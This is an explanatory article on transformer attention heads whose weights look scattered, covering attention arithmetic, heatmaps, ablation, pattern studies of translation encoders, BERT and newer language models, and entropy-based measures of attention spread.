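# Scattered attention heads and whether they have an interpretable function

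## How an attention head works and how its weights are displayed

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each position, and mixes those vectors over several rounds. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes it as the standard architecture for large language models. Attention heads do the mixing. For each position in the text, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions and averages information from them in those proportions. The weights are easy to extract and draw, and many heads follow a rule that is easy to state, such as putting most of the weight on the previous word or on the end of the sentence. A scattered head puts its weight on positions with no evident relation to one another,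 and observers have not found a rule that describes the pattern. Researchers first reported such heads in a translation system and in a language model named BERT, and could not say what they did.

### Tokens, layers and the two models

Before a transformer can process a sentence, a tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (Mareček and Rosa, 2019) examines a translation system whose tokenizer split "vinegrowers" into "vin", "e" and "growers". The model looks up a learned vector for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence, because attention alone does not account for order. Each of these vectors contains 512 numbers in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues.

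The vectors then pass through a stack of layers with the same structure, six in that base model's encoder. Each encoder layer has two parts. The first is multi-head attention, in which several heads run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The second is a feed-forward network that processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer and tested other numbers while holding the amount of computation constant. A single head scored 0.9 points below the best setting on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, and quality also fell with 32 heads. They wanted several heads because a single head has to average everything it gathers into one vector, which blurs the information.

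Each part of the layer has a residual connection, which adds the part's output to its input vector. The layer then rescales the sum. A head therefore modifies the vector at a position without replacing it, and much of the information about the original token can remain in the final layer's output.

Neural machine translation (NMT) systems of this design have an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation one token at a time. Mareček and Rosa trained such systems to translate between English, French and German on 486,272 sentences and studied the encoders, which had six layers of 16 heads, or 96 heads in all. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) released BERT, a general-purpose language model that has only an encoder. Its base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all, and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Devlin and colleagues trained it on two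 tasks. In one, they picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and had the model predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. In the other, the model had to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text.

BERT's input also contains special tokens that don't represent words. Every input starts with a classification token, CLS, and classifiers built on BERT use the final vector at its position as a summary of the whole input. A separator token, SEP, marks the end of each text. (Papers usually write these names as [CLS] and [SEP].) Heads can give weight to these tokens as they can to any other, and BERT's heads give them a lot.

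In both models, a position can give weight to positions on its left and right, but language models that generate text from left to right block all weight to later positions.

### From queries to head output

For a text of $n$ tokens, let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$ when it reaches the head's layer. The head multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical survey, describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what it offers and the value as the information it passes on. They are metaphors, because training sets all three matrices without requiring the vectors to fit these descriptions.

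To find out how much weight position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. It divides this score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. A function named softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Finally the head adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights:

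$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $o_i$ is the head output at position $i$. An exponential is never zero, so every position the head can attend to gets some weight. The weights from each position sum to 1, so the head always has to attend to something.

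Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so its magnitude tends to grow with the number of entries. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which would slow learning. Their keys had 64 entries, so they divided by 8.

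As an example with invented numbers, suppose the text is "vines burned yesterday", each key has four entries (so the divisor is 2), and each value vector has two. Let the query at the position of "burned" be (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vines | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.665, 0) |
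| burned | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.245) |
| yesterday | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (3, 4) | (0.270, 0.360) |

The last column sums to (0.935, 0.605), which is the head's output at "burned". Without the divisor, "vines" would have received 0.87 of the weight instead of 0.67, so the scaling also flattens the distribution. The token "yesterday" has the least weight but supplies more than half of the second number in the output, because its value vector is long.

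Finally, another learned matrix, the output projection, maps the head's output back to the full width of the model. If its rows are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, −1), the two numbers become (0.935, 0.605, 1.540, −0.605), which the residual connection adds to the vector already at "burned".

Vaswani and colleagues describe this last step for all the heads of a layer together: the layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that cutting the large matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result. With $W_V^{(h)}$ for the value matrix of head $h$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ for its block of the output projection, attention adds to position $i$

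$$\sum_{h}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\,x_j\,W_V^{(h)}\,W_O^{(h)}$$

Each head contributes its own term to this sum, so researchers can study or remove one head at a time. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ determine which positions a head draws on, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes from them and in what form it passes this on. A picture of attention tends to obscure this distinction. An account based on the attention weights alone is therefore incomplete, as Cunningham and Cirone (2026) argue in *Contribution Weights*.

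### Reading a heatmap

A head produces one weight for every pair of positions, and the usual way to show them is a square grid. With a query of (0, 0, 2, 0) for "vines" and (0, 2, 0, 0) for "yesterday", the example head yields this one:

| | vines | burned | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **vines** | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| **burned** | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| **yesterday** | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

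The row for "burned" lists the weights that "burned" gives to each word, and the column for "burned" lists the weights it receives. Every row sums to 1, but columns need not. Here the column for "vines" sums to 1.25 and the column for "burned" to 0.82. A heatmap shows the weights as shades instead of numbers. In the heatmaps of Mareček and Rosa, black stands for 0 and white for 1, so a bright diagonal means that each position attends to itself, and a bright vertical bar means that several neighbouring positions attend to the same one. In the heatmap of a scattered head, the bright cells form neither a diagonal nor a vertical bar.

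Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, instead draw the weights as lines between the words in two copies of the sentence. Darker lines mean more weight, and the faintest are invisible. For their tests of grammar, they also merged tokens into words, because BERT's tokenizer had split about 8% of the words in their data. They summed the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them, which kept the total from each word at 1.

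A text of 128 tokens, the longest Clark and colleagues used in their survey of BERT's heads, gives 16,384 weights to display per head and about 2.4 million across the 144 heads. People who describe attention patterns by eye work from a few sentences, and whether they report "no clear pattern" depends on what they thought to look for.

Mareček and Rosa warn that each column label in their heatmaps names a position. The vector at that position is the output of the layer below, which has usually mixed in information from other words already. When a head in layer 5 gives weight to the column "vines", it may be collecting information about the whole clause. This matters little in the first layer, where the vectors come straight from the tokens, and more with each layer above it. The residual connection reduces the problem by carrying much of the original token's information forward, and Mareček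 and Rosa accept the practice of treating a vector as a representation of its token in context.

They also warn that the feed-forward network in a head's layer, which receives the outputs of all the heads in that layer, can blend those outputs, use parts of them or ignore them. Higher layers can do much the same. Elhage and colleagues note that each head writes into a small part of a large vector space, and a later component whose matrices read nothing from that part will not be affected by what the head wrote. So a bright cell is evidence that information was available at a position, but it doesn't show whether anything further up used it.

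### What a head does and whether its weights explain an output

Researchers study two questions about scattered heads. The first is what a head contributes to the model and what would change without it. The second concerns attention weights, which people often cite as the reason a model gave a certain answer. The question is whether that explanation is faithful (it reflects what produced the output) or merely plausible (it looks reasonable to a person).

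Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable and printed examples of heads that seemed to track sentence structure. Clark and colleagues wrote that an attention weight "has a clear meaning", namely how much a word counts in computing the next representation of another word. This is nearly right for the arithmetic inside one head, leaving aside the length of the value vectors. But it doesn't establish how much the word affects the model's answer, which also depends on the other heads, the feed-forward networks and every layer above. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that judges whether a review is favourable and puts its weight on emotional words. These weights look sensible whether or not the verdict depends on those words. Conversely, a scattered head's weights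 show no clear pattern, but its output may still affect the answer.

Looking at weights can suggest what a head does, but Kadem and Zheng hold that only an intervention can test the suggestion. The common intervention is ablation. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the head's term in the sum above by 0 to remove it or 1 to keep it, which leaves every learned parameter unchanged. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that this keeps the constant part of the head's output and removes only the part that varies with the text. Pruning removes heads permanently, usually to make the model smaller, and some methods learn during training which heads to remove.

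The choice of replacement value can greatly affect the result of an ablation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain that an ablation deletes information that later layers needed, but may also "spoof" those layers if the replacement value acts as misleading information or puts the model into a state that never arose in training. Only the damage from deletion measures the head's importance. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that did the least harm. They tested heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences that the model had to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage caused by zeros and 33.0% of the damage caused by the mean. This suggests that most of the damage from zero ablation on that task came from the zeros themselves rather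 than from the loss of information.

Ablating a head also affects later heads, whose queries and keys depend on its output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) therefore distinguishes full ablation, which lets all later attention weights change, from a version that sets the head's output to zero but keeps those weights at their values from a normal run. The second version does not measure a head's effect on where later heads attend.

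## Where scattered heads were found in translation models and BERT

Within about a year of the transformer's publication, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) looked for signs of grammar in the attention heatmaps of trained translation encoders. For *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, they trained models to translate English into seven languages, using between 206,000 sentence pairs (for Turkish) and 51 million (for Czech). Each encoder had six layers of eight heads. They considered a complete visual survey of all 48 heads too difficult, so they looked only at high weights that they could interpret by eye, which excluded scattered heads from their results. In all the models, they found words attending to themselves, to the previous word, to the next word and to the end of the sentence. Attention to the word itself was most common in the first layer.

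They scored every head by linking the words of each sentence into the tree with the highest total attention weight. The score is the percentage of words that the tree attaches to the right grammatical parent, measured on 1,000 annotated English sentences. Random weights scored 10.1 on average, and the best head in any encoder scored 38.87. But a chain that links each word to its neighbour scored 35.08, so the best heads may have scored well mostly by attending to the next word. In the English–Czech encoder, 19 of the 48 heads scored below 15. A low score doesn't show that a head is scattered, because a chain running in the opposite direction is perfectly regular and scored only 10.39.

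### The pattern catalogue of Mareček and Rosa

Mareček and Rosa drew heatmaps of all 96 encoder heads for 10 sentences in each of their six language pairs, 5,760 heatmaps in total. The sentences came from a held-out part of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. A given head usually showed the same pattern in every sentence. The researchers described three kinds of pattern, and some heads fit none of them.

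Diagonals were common in the first layer. In most of them, each position attended to itself, which may pass the token's own information to higher layers. In a partial diagonal, most positions attended to themselves and a few attended elsewhere. Mareček and Rosa suggest that such a head may detect something that occurs only at some positions. In a parallel diagonal, each position attended to the one before or after it, or occasionally to the one two places back.

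About two thirds of the heads contained patterns called balustrades, which are vertical bars that each cover a run of neighbouring positions and usually line up along the diagonal, like the balusters of a stair railing. The bars were longer in some heads than in others, and the long ones often pointed to a punctuation mark or a conjunction. Many bars covered a grammatical phrase, such as a noun with its determiner or a clause between two commas.

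In one or two heads in each encoder, each token attended to all the copies of that token in the sentence and gave them roughly equal weight. In a sentence about burned vineyards, for example, this happened with "of", "have" and "that". These heads sometimes also linked near-copies, such as the singular and plural of a noun.

Mareček and Rosa identified no clear pattern in about a fifth of the heads (roughly 19 of the 96) and had no hypothesis about their function. Only some of these heads followed one of the patterns above, and only at a few positions. The heatmap illustrating this group comes from the English–German encoder, and its caption describes the attention as "rather scattered".

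Mareček and Rosa then tested whether the balustrades reflected grammar. They kept only the largest weight in each row, treated every bar as a candidate phrase, and computed the best-scoring tree of nested phrases for each of 1,000 sentences. These trees matched those of a standard parser better than simple baselines did, by 6 to 13 points on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. They also built sets of heads by repeatedly adding whichever head most improved the precision of the trees. The best sets contained 18 to 32 of the 96 heads. They warn that this selection, made on only 100 sentences, probably inflated the scores. The experiment gives some support to their reading of balustrades, but it has little bearing on the unexplained heads, because a head that doesn't help build phrase trees may still do something else the translation needs.

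### Scattered cells in peaked rows

Mareček and Rosa also observed that attention was "nearly always very peaked", meaning that at each position most heads put nearly all the weight on a single position. A head can be both peaked and scattered, because "peaked" describes the distribution within one row of the heatmap and "scattered" describes how the bright cells are arranged across rows.

A head can be scattered and still concentrate its attention on one word at a time. Suppose that the six words of a sentence give 95% of their weight to words 4, 6, 1, 5, 2 and 4 respectively. The heatmap has one bright cell in each row, and the cells form no diagonal or bar. Each row is still as concentrated as in a head that always attends to the previous word, so at each position the head passes on little more than one value vector rather than an average of the sentence. A head that gives each of the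 six words a sixth of the weight does average the sentence, but it isn't scattered, because it follows a very simple rule.

Mareček and Rosa's remark was about the encoders as a whole, and they gave no separate figure for the unexplained heads, so some of those heads may have spread their attention more evenly. But given their remark, a head with an irregular attention pattern can't be assumed to have spread-out attention.

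A simple rule can also produce an irregular heatmap, as it does for the heads that link copies of a word. Apart from the diagonal, their bright cells fall wherever the sentence repeats a word, so the pattern changes with every sentence. Mareček and Rosa could recognise the rule because they had printed the tokens along the edges of the heatmap. Someone who saw only the shading might well have put these heads in the unexplained group.

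### The five classes of Kovaleva and colleagues

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, studied the base version of BERT, with its 144 heads. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on each of seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding, and inspected the resulting heatmaps. They distinguished five classes:

| Class | What the heatmap shows |
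|---|---|
| Vertical | Most positions attend to the same token, mainly CLS or SEP |
| Diagonal | Each position attends to the previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal | A mixture of these two patterns |
| Block | In an input of two sentences, each position attends within its own sentence |
| Heterogeneous | The weights vary greatly with the input and have no distinct structure |

A block heatmap has two bright squares along the diagonal, one for each sentence. The heterogeneous class is the nearest equivalent to Mareček and Rosa's unexplained heads, although it contains maps, each showing one head's weights on one input, rather than heads.

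To estimate how common each class was, Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 maps by hand, 30% of which were vertical. They used these maps to train a convolutional neural network, a type of model often used to recognise images, to sort maps into the five classes. The network reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps. They then applied it to maps from up to 1,000 examples of each task.

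The heterogeneous share of the maps ranged from 32% on MRPC to 61% on QQP, with the other five tasks in between. The other four classes made up the rest, a large part of which was vertical, diagonal or a mixture of the two. The heterogeneous share on QQP was almost twice that on MRPC, even though both tasks involve judging whether two short texts mean the same thing (in QQP, the texts are questions from the website Quora). The share evidently depends on the fine-tuning or the texts, so no single percentage describes BERT in general.

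We also can't conclude from these figures that BERT has more scattered heads than a translation encoder. Kovaleva and colleagues had no class for balustrades, so they would have had to put a map with short bars at irregular intervals into one of their five classes, quite possibly the heterogeneous one. They would probably have put a head that linked copies of a word in the heterogeneous class too.

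### Unexplained heads or candidates for meaning

The two teams drew nearly opposite conclusions from irregular maps. Mareček and Rosa listed them as a remainder and looked for grammar in the regular balustrades. Kovaleva and colleagues hypothesised that heterogeneous maps were the most likely to capture linguistic features needed for understanding. They called the 32% to 61% an upper bound on the share of heads that could carry meaningful structure beyond adjacency and special tokens. (In a caption, they extended this possibility to block maps.)

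They reasoned by elimination. A head that attends to the previous token does so whatever the sentence means, and a head that attends to SEP does so in every text. A head that picks out the subject of a verb or the noun a pronoun refers to has to change its targets from sentence to sentence, so its attention map will look irregular. Irregularity is therefore a plausible sign of such a relation, but it doesn't prove there is one, because the attention weights of a head that does nothing useful can also vary with the input.

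Kovaleva and colleagues looked for relations directly and found few. In one test, they used FrameNet, a database in which annotators have marked the words that fill roles in a situation, such as the buyer and the seller in a transaction. They chose 473 short sentences in which the related words stood at least two tokens apart, so that attention to neighbours could not explain a link. Two of the 144 heads tended to give high weight to the annotated links. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, both attended strongly from "agitated" to "he". But disabling either head did not reduce accuracy on any of the GLUE tasks. When Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that linked verbs to their subjects or pronouns to nouns, the candidates had diagonal maps. English often puts such words side by side, so they could not separate the grammatical relation from attention to neighbours.

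That result and the balustrades both weaken the elimination argument. Regular-looking maps may carry grammatical information, so the heterogeneous maps are not the only candidates for carrying it. The two teams also discarded different patterns. A vertical stripe in BERT usually runs down the whole map and shows attention to CLS or SEP, while a baluster in a translation encoder is a short bar whose ends often coincide with the ends of a phrase.

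The best evidence that an irregular attention map can be useful came from two BERT heads that affected performance on two GLUE tasks, one on sentence similarity and one on whether a text implies a statement. When Kovaleva and colleagues checked the maps by hand, they found that both heads gave high weight to words that appeared in both input sentences. Comparing two sentences word by word is a sensible approach to both tasks. The pattern also resembles the copy-linking rule that Mareček and Rosa had found in translation encoders. Kovaleva and colleagues could not find a similar interpretation for the heads that affected performance on other tasks.

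### How far labels by eye can be trusted

Mareček and Rosa's "about a fifth" is a rounded estimate from 10 sentences per language pair. That may be enough to recognise a diagonal, which appears in every sentence, but it is weak evidence that a head has no rule, particularly if the rule concerns something rare. For example, a head that responded only to negation would show no consistent pattern if none of the 10 sentences contained a "not".

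Neither team reports how often two people would give the same map the same label. Kovaleva and colleagues used a neural network to label thousands of maps, but they trained it on their own 400 judgements, and it could only assign one of their five classes. Both teams based their categories on patterns people could recognise: lines, bars, squares and, for Mareček and Rosa, repeated words. "Heterogeneous" and "no clear pattern" both mean that these patterns are absent, so the heads given these labels may have nothing else in common.

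Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, tried to do without human labels. They used the large version of BERT, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in all, and which had been fine-tuned to answer questions. They described each head by 21 numbers. Sixteen of these record how much weight goes to positions at various distances. Guan and colleagues divided the possible distances in a text of $L$ tokens into 16 bands of equal width. If $B_i$ is the set of distances above zero that fall in band $i$, the number for that band is

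$$F_i=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{s}\sum_{d\in B_i}\left(\alpha_{s,s-d}+\alpha_{s,s+d}\right)$$

where the two terms are the weights that position $s$ gives to the positions $d$ steps to its left and right, and a position beyond the end of the text counts as zero. The other five numbers record the weight that positions give to themselves, to CLS, to SEP, to commas and to full stops. Guan and colleagues averaged all 21 over 1,000 texts and sorted the heads with k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of clusters so that each item lies close to its cluster's average. They chose four clusters:

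| Cluster | Share of heads | Where much of the weight goes | Where the heads are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26.04% | Distant positions | Mainly the first layers |
| Diagonal | 25.56% | Nearby positions, with some to special tokens and punctuation | Almost all layers |
| Dense and vertical | 34.11% | Distant positions, special tokens and punctuation | Mainly the middle layers |
| Vertical | 13.28% | Special tokens and punctuation | Mainly the higher layers |

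(The published shares add up to 99%.) When Guan and colleagues refitted the clusters ten times on random halves of the data, about 95% of the heads stayed in the same cluster. This reproducible division broadly matches what Kovaleva and colleagues had seen by eye. Guan and colleagues preferred four clusters partly because they could interpret the resulting patterns. Three or five clusters were also stable, but people could not tell their patterns apart.

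None of the four clusters corresponds to scattered heads, because the features can't distinguish them from heads that spread their weight broadly. A scattered head might give nearly all its weight to one distant token at each position, with no evident rule determining which one. Averaged over many positions and texts, its weight in each distance band could match that of a head that spreads its weight evenly, in which case Guan and colleagues' method would put both in the dense cluster.

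### Surveys of newer language models

These early studies covered models with at most 384 heads, all of which could attend in both directions. More recent surveys have examined models that generate text from left to right. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) inspected heatmaps of Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 272 heads. Most heads attended to the first token or to the current position. Others attended uniformly, mostly in the lower layers, or showed a sparse, irregular pattern that the paper labels "Random". Heads seemed to keep their pattern whatever the input, as Mareček and Rosa had found, but Sok and colleagues note that this needs a more rigorous test.

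The first token in such models is usually an attention sink, a position that receives much weight although it carries little content. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) measured how common this is with an automatic screen for six fixed patterns. For each pattern, the screen divides the weight a head gives to the pattern's targets by the weight they would get if attention were spread evenly. It assigns the head to the pattern with the highest ratio, provided that ratio is at least 30. In the research model Pythia 410M and in models with about a billion parameters, the screen classified at least 70% of the heads as first-token heads. A head that gives most of its weight to the first token may still serve another function with the rest, so Xu screens all heads separately for each pattern of interest.

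Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of all attention weight went to sinks, which Oskin set aside. Twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to tokens 17 to 64 places back, or to content words at least 65 places back, accounted for 82.7% of the non-sink weight. The remainder went to distant function words such as articles. One head was nearly pure, with almost all its non-sink weight on one operation. Eighteen were mixed, and the other 1,005 were "diffuse". In the median head, the leading operation held only 23% of the non-sink weight.

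"Diffuse" here means that a head divides its weight among Oskin's categories, so the result doesn't show that almost every head in the model is scattered. Some of the categories are narrow. Tokens 2 to 8 places back and tokens 9 to 16 places back, for example, count as separate operations. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure local heads. An automatic census applies its rules consistently to every head, which inspection by eye cannot do, but people still choose the rules. The leading operation in 490 of the 1,024 heads was "content words at least 65 places back", a broad category that doesn't specify which of those words a head will select.

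Surveys that score heads by function also leave most of them unlabeled. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) found that in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, fewer than 7% of heads had an importance score above 0.001 for any of eight functions, which included retrieval, syntax and arithmetic. A head below that threshold may be unimportant or may do something outside the eight functions.

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, avoided fixed categories, arguing that manual inspection and hand-written rules don't scale and may miss unfamiliar patterns. They trained an image model to fill in hidden parts of 72 million heatmaps from StarCoder2, a family of code models. They then used the image model's internal representations to cluster about 110,000 maps per head. The clusters included familiar diagonals and vertical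 lines, but also squares with bright diagonals that recurred at different sizes and that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had described before. When the input was random tokens, few structures appeared and the squares vanished. Katzy and colleagues think this suggests that the squares accompany meaningful computation, but they did not establish what the squares do.

Katzy and colleagues had to put the weights on a logarithmic scale before their image model could learn the patterns, because a few very large weights dominated each map. A heatmap that shades from 0 to 1, like those of Mareček and Rosa, makes small weights almost invisible, so a head may have structure that an observer can't see. Katzy and colleagues also found that some heads produced many different patterns, especially in the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. In the 3-billion-parameter model, most heads produced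 only a few. The impression that a head always shows the same pattern therefore holds only for some heads.

Other recent work lends support to the view that irregular maps can be informative. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, divide the patterns in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B into predictable ones, whose targets shift smoothly as the model generates text, and unpredictable ones, whose targets jump about. Their main example of the second kind is the retrieval head, which searches the whole preceding text for relevant information. Its map looks random, yet earlier studies had found such heads crucial for using long texts. Yang and colleagues trace the jumps to the queries. The keys of earlier tokens stay fixed during generation, so apart from the effect of changing distances, a head's scores can change only if its query does. They prove that, for a query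 $q_t$ and a vector of scores $a_t$ at step $t$,

$$\lVert a_{t+1}-a_t\rVert_\infty \;\ge\; c_1\lVert q_{t+1}-q_t\rVert - c_2$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, provided that the change in the query is not orthogonal to all the keys. (The left side is the largest change in any single score.) A large enough change in the query thus forces at least one score to change substantially. This explains how a map can come to look random, but it applies equally to a head that retrieves something and to one that does not.

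In his census, Oskin found a rule behind one case of this kind of long-distance attention. Sixteen heads, mostly in the middle layers of Mistral-7B, attended to earlier occurrences of the current word. Oskin tried to predict the model's next token by copying the token after the attended occurrence. This rule applied at 10% to 20% of positions and was right in about half of those cases or somewhat more. The heads did not simply choose the most recent occurrence, or the one with the most similar wording before it. After "said the", for instance, they attended to "said my convict to the", hundreds of tokens earlier, which had continued with "sergeant". On a heatmap, a bright cell at that distance would look arbitrary. Finding the rule took a search through all 1,024 heads and tests on about 470,000 positions, far more than anyone could do by looking at 10 sentences. Oskin ablated none of these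 heads, so the evidence that the model relies on them for its predictions is still indirect.

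## How to measure the spread of a head's attention

A scattered head can concentrate its attention on a few positions in every row, so spread within a row and irregularity across rows need separate measures. Spread depends only on the sizes of the weights, which makes it easier to measure than irregularity, which depends on which positions receive them. Most published figures measure spread, so a high figure doesn't show that a head's attention follows no rule.

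### Entropy and related measures

The usual measure of spread is attention entropy. For position $i$ it is

$$H_i=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}$$

where a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one position has all the weight, and it reaches its ceiling, $\log n$, when all $n$ positions have equal weight. The ceiling is 3.69 nats for a text of 40 tokens and 4.85 nats for 128 tokens. In a model that generates text from left to right, position $i$ can attend to only $i$ positions, so its ceiling is $\log i$.

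Dividing the entropy $H$ by its maximum, $\ln n$, gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this version and computes it only at the last token, which can attend to the whole input. Entropy can also be converted to an effective number of positions, $e^{H}$, which is the number of equally weighted positions that would have the same entropy. This equals $n$ raised to the power of the normalised entropy, so a normalised entropy of 0.5 corresponds to about 9 effective positions in a text of 78 tokens and about 61 in a text of 3,760 tokens.

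A simpler measure is the average maximum weight, which is the largest weight in each row, averaged over rows. It can give a different impression from entropy. For example, if one of 40 positions gets half the weight and the other 39 share the rest equally, the maximum weight is 0.5, but the entropy is 2.52 nats, or about 12.5 effective positions. The two measures are linked, however, because entropy can't be lower than $-\log$ of the largest weight. If no position gets more than 10%, the entropy is at least 2.30 nats and there are at least ten effective positions.

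Researchers usually average a head's entropy over many rows, which can hide differences between rows. If half the rows put all their weight on one position and the other half spread it evenly over 40, the average is 1.84 nats. That corresponds to about six effective positions, although each row has either one or 40.

### Three heads on a 40-token sentence

Consider a 40-token sentence that contains the word "of" four times, and take the row for one of these copies in three invented heads:

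| Head | Where the weight goes | Largest weight | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Effective positions | Visible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy head | A quarter to each "of" | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.38 | 4 | Yes |
| Four-word head | A quarter to each of four unrelated words | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.38 | 4 | No |
| One-word head | All to one unpredictable word | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

The copy head and the four-word head get identical figures, although only the copy head follows a visible rule. This is because entropy, the largest weight and the effective number of positions depend only on the values of the weights, not on which positions have them. The one-word head has no spread, but its target is as hard to predict as the four-word head's targets.

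The copy head is an idealised version of the copy-linking heads that Mareček and Rosa found in translation encoders. If such a head splits its weight evenly among a token's occurrences, the entropy is 0 when the token occurs once, 0.69 when it occurs twice and 1.39 when it occurs four times. A head can therefore follow the same rule in every row and still have very different entropies from row to row.

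### Broad heads in BERT and GPT-2

Clark and colleagues computed the average entropy of each BERT head's attention on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, had very broad attention and typically put no more than 10% of the weight on any one word. Clark and colleagues describe the output of such a head as roughly a "bag-of-vectors" representation of the sentence, a blend of many words.

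Clark and colleagues also measured the entropy of attention from the CLS token alone. In most layers it was close to the average for all tokens, but in the last layer it was 3.89 nats, equivalent to attending evenly to about 49 positions. For a passage of 128 tokens, that is 80% of the maximum entropy. They think this makes sense because BERT's next-passage training task used the final CLS vector, which therefore had to draw on the whole input. Their explanation rests on the match between the pattern and the training task, but it gives broad attention a plausible purpose.

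Attention sinks complicate such measurements. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that the heads of GPT-2 small gave 57% of their attention to the first token on average, and that some gave it more than 97%. Suppose a head gives 57% to the first of 40 tokens and spreads the rest evenly over the other 39. It has fewer than 10 effective positions if we include the first token and 39 if we exclude it. If the head gives the first token 97% instead, the count including that token drops to 1.3, while the count excluding it is still 39.

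Vig and Belinkov excluded the first token's attention weight and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. They skipped positions where the first token received more than 90% of the attention, because rescaling would have inflated the small remaining weights. After these corrections, many heads in the two lowest layers had high entropy, including one that spread its attention roughly evenly over all previous tokens.

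In the same model, heads with higher entropy tended to attend to tokens further away (correlation 0.61). But the head with the longest average attention distance, 14.2 tokens, had one of the lowest entropies, 0.41 nats, equivalent to 1.5 effective positions. It attended to individual words in repeated phrases, which were often far apart. Like the copy-linking heads, it could easily look irregular on a heatmap.

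### Entropy by layer in newer models

Not every model attends broadly throughout its lower layers, as BERT and GPT-2 do. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured entropy by layer on Wikipedia texts of up to 512 tokens. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, entropy fell steadily from 3.91 nats in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 23, or from about 50 effective positions to about two. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was already down to 0.91 nats in layer 3, then rose to 2.25 in layer 8 and fell to 1.02 in layer 14. In GPT-2, it went up and down and ended at 2.32 nats in the last layer.

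Chen and colleagues measured normalised entropy in Llama-3.2-1B and two Qwen3 models on 11 tasks, from school arithmetic to questions about long documents. In all three models and on every task, entropy dropped sharply in the lowest layers, rose and fell in the middle, and rose again before a final decline. The Llama result broadly agrees with Dangal and Shakya's profile, although the two studies used different texts and formulas.

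The two Qwen3 models have the same layout, 28 layers of 16 heads, but vectors of different widths. Their entropies matched closely head by head, while the Llama model, with a different layout, had a different pattern. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that entropy patterns are closely related to architecture. But the two Qwen3 models belong to one family and may share much of their training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of layout from the effect of training.

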